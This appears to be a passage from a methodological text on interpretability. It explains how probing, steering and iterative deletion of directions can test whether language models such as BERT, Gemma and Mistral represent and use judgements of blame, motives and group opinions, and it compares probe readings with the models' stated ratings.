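| Always guessing the most common label | 59.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe accuracy | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| Word prediction before removal | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Word prediction after removal | 94.2% | 61.9% |
| Word prediction after removing random directions | 93.8% | 89.7% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase well, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, although six is a small number for such a test. The result for phrases also holds only for the last layer and for an easy task, in which BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

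A blame probe needs the same kind of evidence before researchers can say that it reads the model's judgement. They can examine stories on which the model and people disagree, shift the activations along a direction, or delete the blame information and ask the model for a new verdict.

### Stories on which the model and people disagree

Suppose the model's verdict matches that of most human readers in 420 of the 480 invented stories. Researchers can train the probe on these 420 alone, so that the training labels favour neither the model's verdict nor the readers', and apply it to the other 60. They still hold out one setting at a time. With two classes, the probe's output must match either the model's verdict or the readers' in each of the 60 stories.

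| Invented result | Correct on held-out shared stories | Sides with the model | Sides with the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 85% | 48 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Probe B | 85% | 15 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Probe C | 85% | 31 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The three probes look equally good on the shared stories. Probe A mostly predicts the model's verdict, even where readers disagree with it. Probe B probably detects something in the text that matters more to readers than to the model. Probe C may detect neither the model's verdict nor a feature of that kind, or the 60 stories may be borderline cases. A probe with random outputs would match the model's verdict on about 22 to 38 of them.

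Probe A may only restate the model's output or share a shortcut with the model, so its result doesn't prove that it reads a judgement. The test is therefore most useful at earlier layers and on stories that have passed the swaps.

When the model gives a graded rating instead of a verdict, a probe can disagree with the rating to varying degrees, so the probe's output and the rating need a common scale.

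### The motives of a whistleblower

Wu and Shi built such a scale to find out why models attribute kinder motives to a whistleblower than people do. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague bills the health insurer for services she never provided. Depending on the version, he tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department (internal disclosure), the authorities (external disclosure) or a national newspaper. Wu and Shi prompt Gemma 4 12B to answer as a person of a given age and gender, and to rate a statement such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" from 1 to 6. The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm.

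Wu and Shi did not have the model generate any text. At the token where it would give its answer, they computed its rating from the probabilities of the six digits and applied a probe to the activation. The rating should be lower than the probe reading if the model represented a motive but withheld it, and higher if the model added a motive only when answering.

The probes' training texts describe 70 everyday events, such as a tenant telling the landlord about a neighbour's forbidden dog. Each event has four versions with the same background and action. Only the last sentence, which gives the motive, differs. The tenant believes in rules, worries about the lonely dog, hopes to get the neighbour's larger flat, or wants to cause trouble after an argument. The action therefore gives no clue to the motive. For the wish to harm, each event also has a version that denies this motive and another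 that denies a kind motive before stating the hostile one, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting a negation or a hostile phrase. Three volunteers judged the motives in the four main versions, and their answers matched the intended ones 98% of the time.

The researchers tested the probes by five-fold cross-validation and kept all versions of an event in the same fold. They recorded every third layer and admitted a layer only under these conditions:

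- The probe had an AUROC of at least 0.8 on held-out events.
- Adding "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon" to the scenario changed the reading by less than 0.2.
- For the wish to harm, a sentence denying the motive left the reading below 0.5.

None of these conditions depends on whether the probe agrees with the rating, so choosing layers this way does not directly favour either explanation. The selected layers were mostly late, from 27 or 33 to 45 out of 48, and the final reading is the average over them.

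To compare the probe with the rating, the researchers rescaled both:

reading = (score − mean for texts with the opposite motive) / (mean for texts with the motive − mean for texts with the opposite motive).

The opposite of concern for others is self-interest, and the opposite of duty is the wish to harm. As an invented example, suppose the model's average rating of concern for others is 2 for the texts about self-interest and 5 for the texts about concern. A rating of 5.6 for Dr Bauer then becomes (5.6 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1.2, so the model rates his concern higher than it does, on average, in texts that state it outright. The actual results for internal disclosure follow.

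| Motive | Probe reading | Rating | Rating minus probe reading, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |

The results for external disclosure were similar. Wu and Shi conclude that the profile is kind partly because the model represents little self-interest or malice in the whistleblower and rates him accordingly, and partly because it reports more duty and concern for others than it represents.

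The researchers registered the competing explanations, the layers and the decision rule in advance, and a second run with new simulated respondents gave almost identical results. But the second run is weak evidence about other cases, because the respondents' ages and genders hardly affect the readings. All the readings come from one scenario, so a second story about a different kind of conduct would be a better test.

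### Stated and inferred motives

The probes were trained on texts that state a motive, but the original scenario states none. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the probes also respond to motives that the model has to infer. Wu and Shi first added a sentence stating the motive. The reading for the wish to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the reading for self-interest rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. They then added sentences that only imply a motive. The changes below are averages over the three kinds of disclosure.

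| Added sentence | Motive it implies | Change in probe reading | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Bauer has a duty to check the billing | Duty | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| His own patients are at risk | Concern for others | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| He and his colleague compete for a position | Self-interest | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| He resents his colleague | Wish to harm | 0.24 | 0.20 |

(The zero points differ from those in the previous table, so the sizes are not comparable between the two.)

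The probe for the wish to harm passes this test. It also gave higher readings for the 17 everyday events whose background contains a reason for resentment, even without a sentence about the motive. The self-interest probe fails because its reading barely moved when the rivalry raised the rating by half the distance between the two reference points. The interval for the change in the probe reading is −0.05 to 0.32, which is well below the change in the rating. This probe may detect stated self-interest but miss most of the self-interest the model infers. If so, its low reading in the original scenario is weak evidence that the model represents little self-interest there.

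The same weakness could produce part of the gap for concern for others, since the sentence about patients raised the rating twice as much as the probe reading. If the probe misses half of an inferred motive, an honest rating will look exaggerated. The gap for duty is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because the probe responded to the implied duty at least as strongly as the rating did. But the rating of 1.18 need not be an exaggeration, because exposing insurance fraud may be a clearer case of moral duty than telling a landlord about a dog, even if the text about the dog mentions rules.

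As in the study by Yu and colleagues, the probes could also be reading part of the answer the model is about to give, which would make them tend to agree with the rating. They clearly do more than that, because their readings for duty and concern did not match the ratings. For the two hostile motives, however, we would expect the probes to agree with the ratings under either explanation.

The interval for the wish to harm, from −0.12 to 0.06, is also a problem because the estimate of −0.12 lies at its lower end. Wu and Shi used a bootstrap over the 70 events and refitted the probe for each draw. Bootstrap results usually fall on both sides of the original estimate, but here nearly all lie above it. This may be because each draw contains only about 44 different events, which could change the refitted probe systematically.

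Another standard method, the basic bootstrap, allows for such a shift by reflecting the interval around the estimate. The lower end is then 2 × (−0.12) − 0.06 = −0.30, and the upper end is 2 × (−0.12) + 0.12 = −0.12. This interval excludes zero, as does the one for external disclosure (−0.36 to −0.15). Under the study's decision rule, this would mean that the model suppresses some malice in its ratings. Neither method is clearly reliable when the estimate is this far from the centre of the interval, so the study does not rule out slight suppression.

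Any such suppression would be small. The difference is a quarter of the gap for duty, and it stayed between −0.08 and −0.20 when the researchers moved the zero point of the scale. The model's free answers also support their account. In a similar story about an insurance company, the answers hardly ever mentioned a wish to harm, but 55 to 93% did when an added sentence gave the employee a grudge. An added sentence about moving an armchair left the share at 0 to 7%. The model evidently names malice when the story supplies a reason for it. Wu and Shi caution that a reading near zero means only that there is no linear signal along the probe's direction, so the model may still have relevant information.

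### Steering with directions of equal length

Any large change to a model's activations may disturb the model, so steering with the probe's direction needs to be compared with steering with random vectors of the same length, as in the study of blame by Yu and colleagues.

Wu and Shi first took the difference between the average activations for the wish to harm and for concern for others. Adding this vector at the answer token raised the rating of the wish to harm, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Five random directions of the same length left only 3 to 5% of the probability on the digits, so the model practically stopped giving ratings. This shows that the motive direction is unusual, but it leaves no ratings to compare. As a better control, Wu and Shi took the difference between duty and self-interest, removed its overlap with the first direction and gave it the same length. This second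 direction changed the rating of concern for others and left the rating of the wish to harm almost unchanged, while the first direction did the reverse.

Steering with the probe's own weights did not work. Along the probe's direction, the average activations for the two motives were only 0.07 units apart, compared with 20.6 along the difference of means. Pushes of up to five times that 0.07 hardly changed the rating, and pushes 10 to 20 times as long could stop the model from answering with a digit. The steering results therefore support the difference of means but provide little evidence about the direction the probe reads.

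In a second experiment, the researchers steered each motive until its average rating matched that of human participants. This worked for all four motives, but the other ratings moved too. Steering towards the wish to harm also raised self-interest and concern for others, and steering away from concern for others lowered all the other ratings. Wu and Shi say that the shifts followed valence, meaning whether a motive is good or bad. But steering that raises both the wish to harm and concern for others looks more like a push towards higher numbers. That cannot be the whole effect, because steering about half as strong changed the ratings selectively in the first experiment.

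Researchers have also steered warmth and competence. In *SCoUT* (AAAI 2026), Wu, Li and Xue asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two social groups is warmer or more competent, and used its choices to fit a score for each of 98 groups. The labels are therefore the model's own judgements. Probes on single attention heads predicted the ranking with correlations of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence.

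The researchers then had the model write reviews of professors while they shifted the activations of the best attention heads along the probes' directions. A separate classifier scored how communal the language was, as a proxy for warmth. The average score fell by 17.1 points when they shifted the activations one way and rose by 29.2 when they shifted them the other way, although for Hispanic men it rose both times. These opposite effects on the average make it unlikely that the intervention merely disrupted the model. But Wu and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, and for competence they give only an example, in which a hesitant intern becomes a confident one.

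### Removing one direction is not enough

Steering shows that a direction can affect the model's answer, but not that the model needs that direction. To test whether it does, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result is weak evidence whether or not performance drops.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and both are 1 for "blame" and 0 for "no blame". A probe that uses only the first entry becomes useless when that entry is deleted, but a new probe can read the label equally well from the second. The deletion changes the model's verdicts if the later layers use the first entry, but not if they use the second. The activation still contains the label in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without the label.

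Jiang found this in small models that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After one direction was deleted, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy almost every time, for instance reaching 98.8% compared with 98.7% before. On a task about nested brackets, one model lost about a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though a new probe could still read the depth of nesting perfectly. On two other tasks, the loss was at most 4.9%, which could easily be mistaken for proof that the models did not use the information.

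Jiang then repeated the deletion, as Elazar and colleagues had done, until new probes performed at chance or 100 directions had been removed. On those two tasks, the models now lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. A small effect from removing one direction, such as the 2 to 11% that Liga and colleagues found for moral judgements, therefore doesn't rule out that a model relies on the information much more heavily.

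Repeatedly deleting the directions that probes find can also show that a model does not need information that a probe can read. In one training run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), and the model did the task as well as before. But the information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which this method cannot remove.

The test is harder to carry out on larger models. In two pretrained models with activations of 768 numbers, removing 256 directions reduced the accuracy above chance on the odd-or-even task by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. But new probes fell to chance in only four of the 16 runs with pretrained models, so most of the deletions were incomplete. In the bracket task, the activations had 128 numbers and the limit was 100 directions. Removing that many random directions also did serious damage,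 so Jiang compared the models on that task after removing only 32.

With the invented stories, only the accuracy on held-out settings could show when to stop. Even at 50% accuracy, 480 stories might be too few to find any remaining directions.

Deletion may also remove too much. If blameworthy characters usually cause more harm, removing "blame" also removes part of "harm". Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the deleted property back as a separate input and retraining its output layer. For parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy rose to 97.3%, slightly above its original level because the retraining helped. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other information. The check would work for foreknowledge or duty, but it would be pointless for the model's own verdict, because the input would then contain the answer.

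### Readable, faithful and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applies several of these tests to the opinions of demographic groups. It covers 169 groups with two attributes each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compares the language model Mistral-7B with real answers from Pew Research Center surveys. The study separates three properties that are easy to confuse when looking only at a single probe score.

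Robbani trained a probe on one attention head to predict how a group's answers are distributed, leaving one group out of the training data at a time. The predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own answers were. But the training data still included other groups' answers to the same survey questions, and a baseline that averaged those groups' real answers to each question did better than the probe. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline's average error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the model. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, and it could hardly rank the groups on any single question.

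Averaged over many questions, groups that give similar answers also tend to have similar activations. The correlation between the distances in answers and the distances in activations reached 0.63 after correction for the choice of the best head, but it was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

Mistral made little use of this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani also copied activations at the identity words from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time. At layer 11, which earlier results had singled out, only the groups defined by race and political ideology showed an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and their arrangement was among the least faithful. The groups defined by age and party, whose arrangement was the most faithful,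 showed no such effect. The tests had only 12 pairs of groups for each combination of attributes, and changing a single layer might not affect the answers of a model that stores the same information in several layers. The copying experiments covered only Mistral.

Changing the prompt took the least work of these tests, and it roughly limits what the other tests can find. In the freezer story, too, if the model's probability of "blame" is the same whether or not Marta knows about the insulin, her knowledge has little influence on the verdict, however well a probe can decode it.
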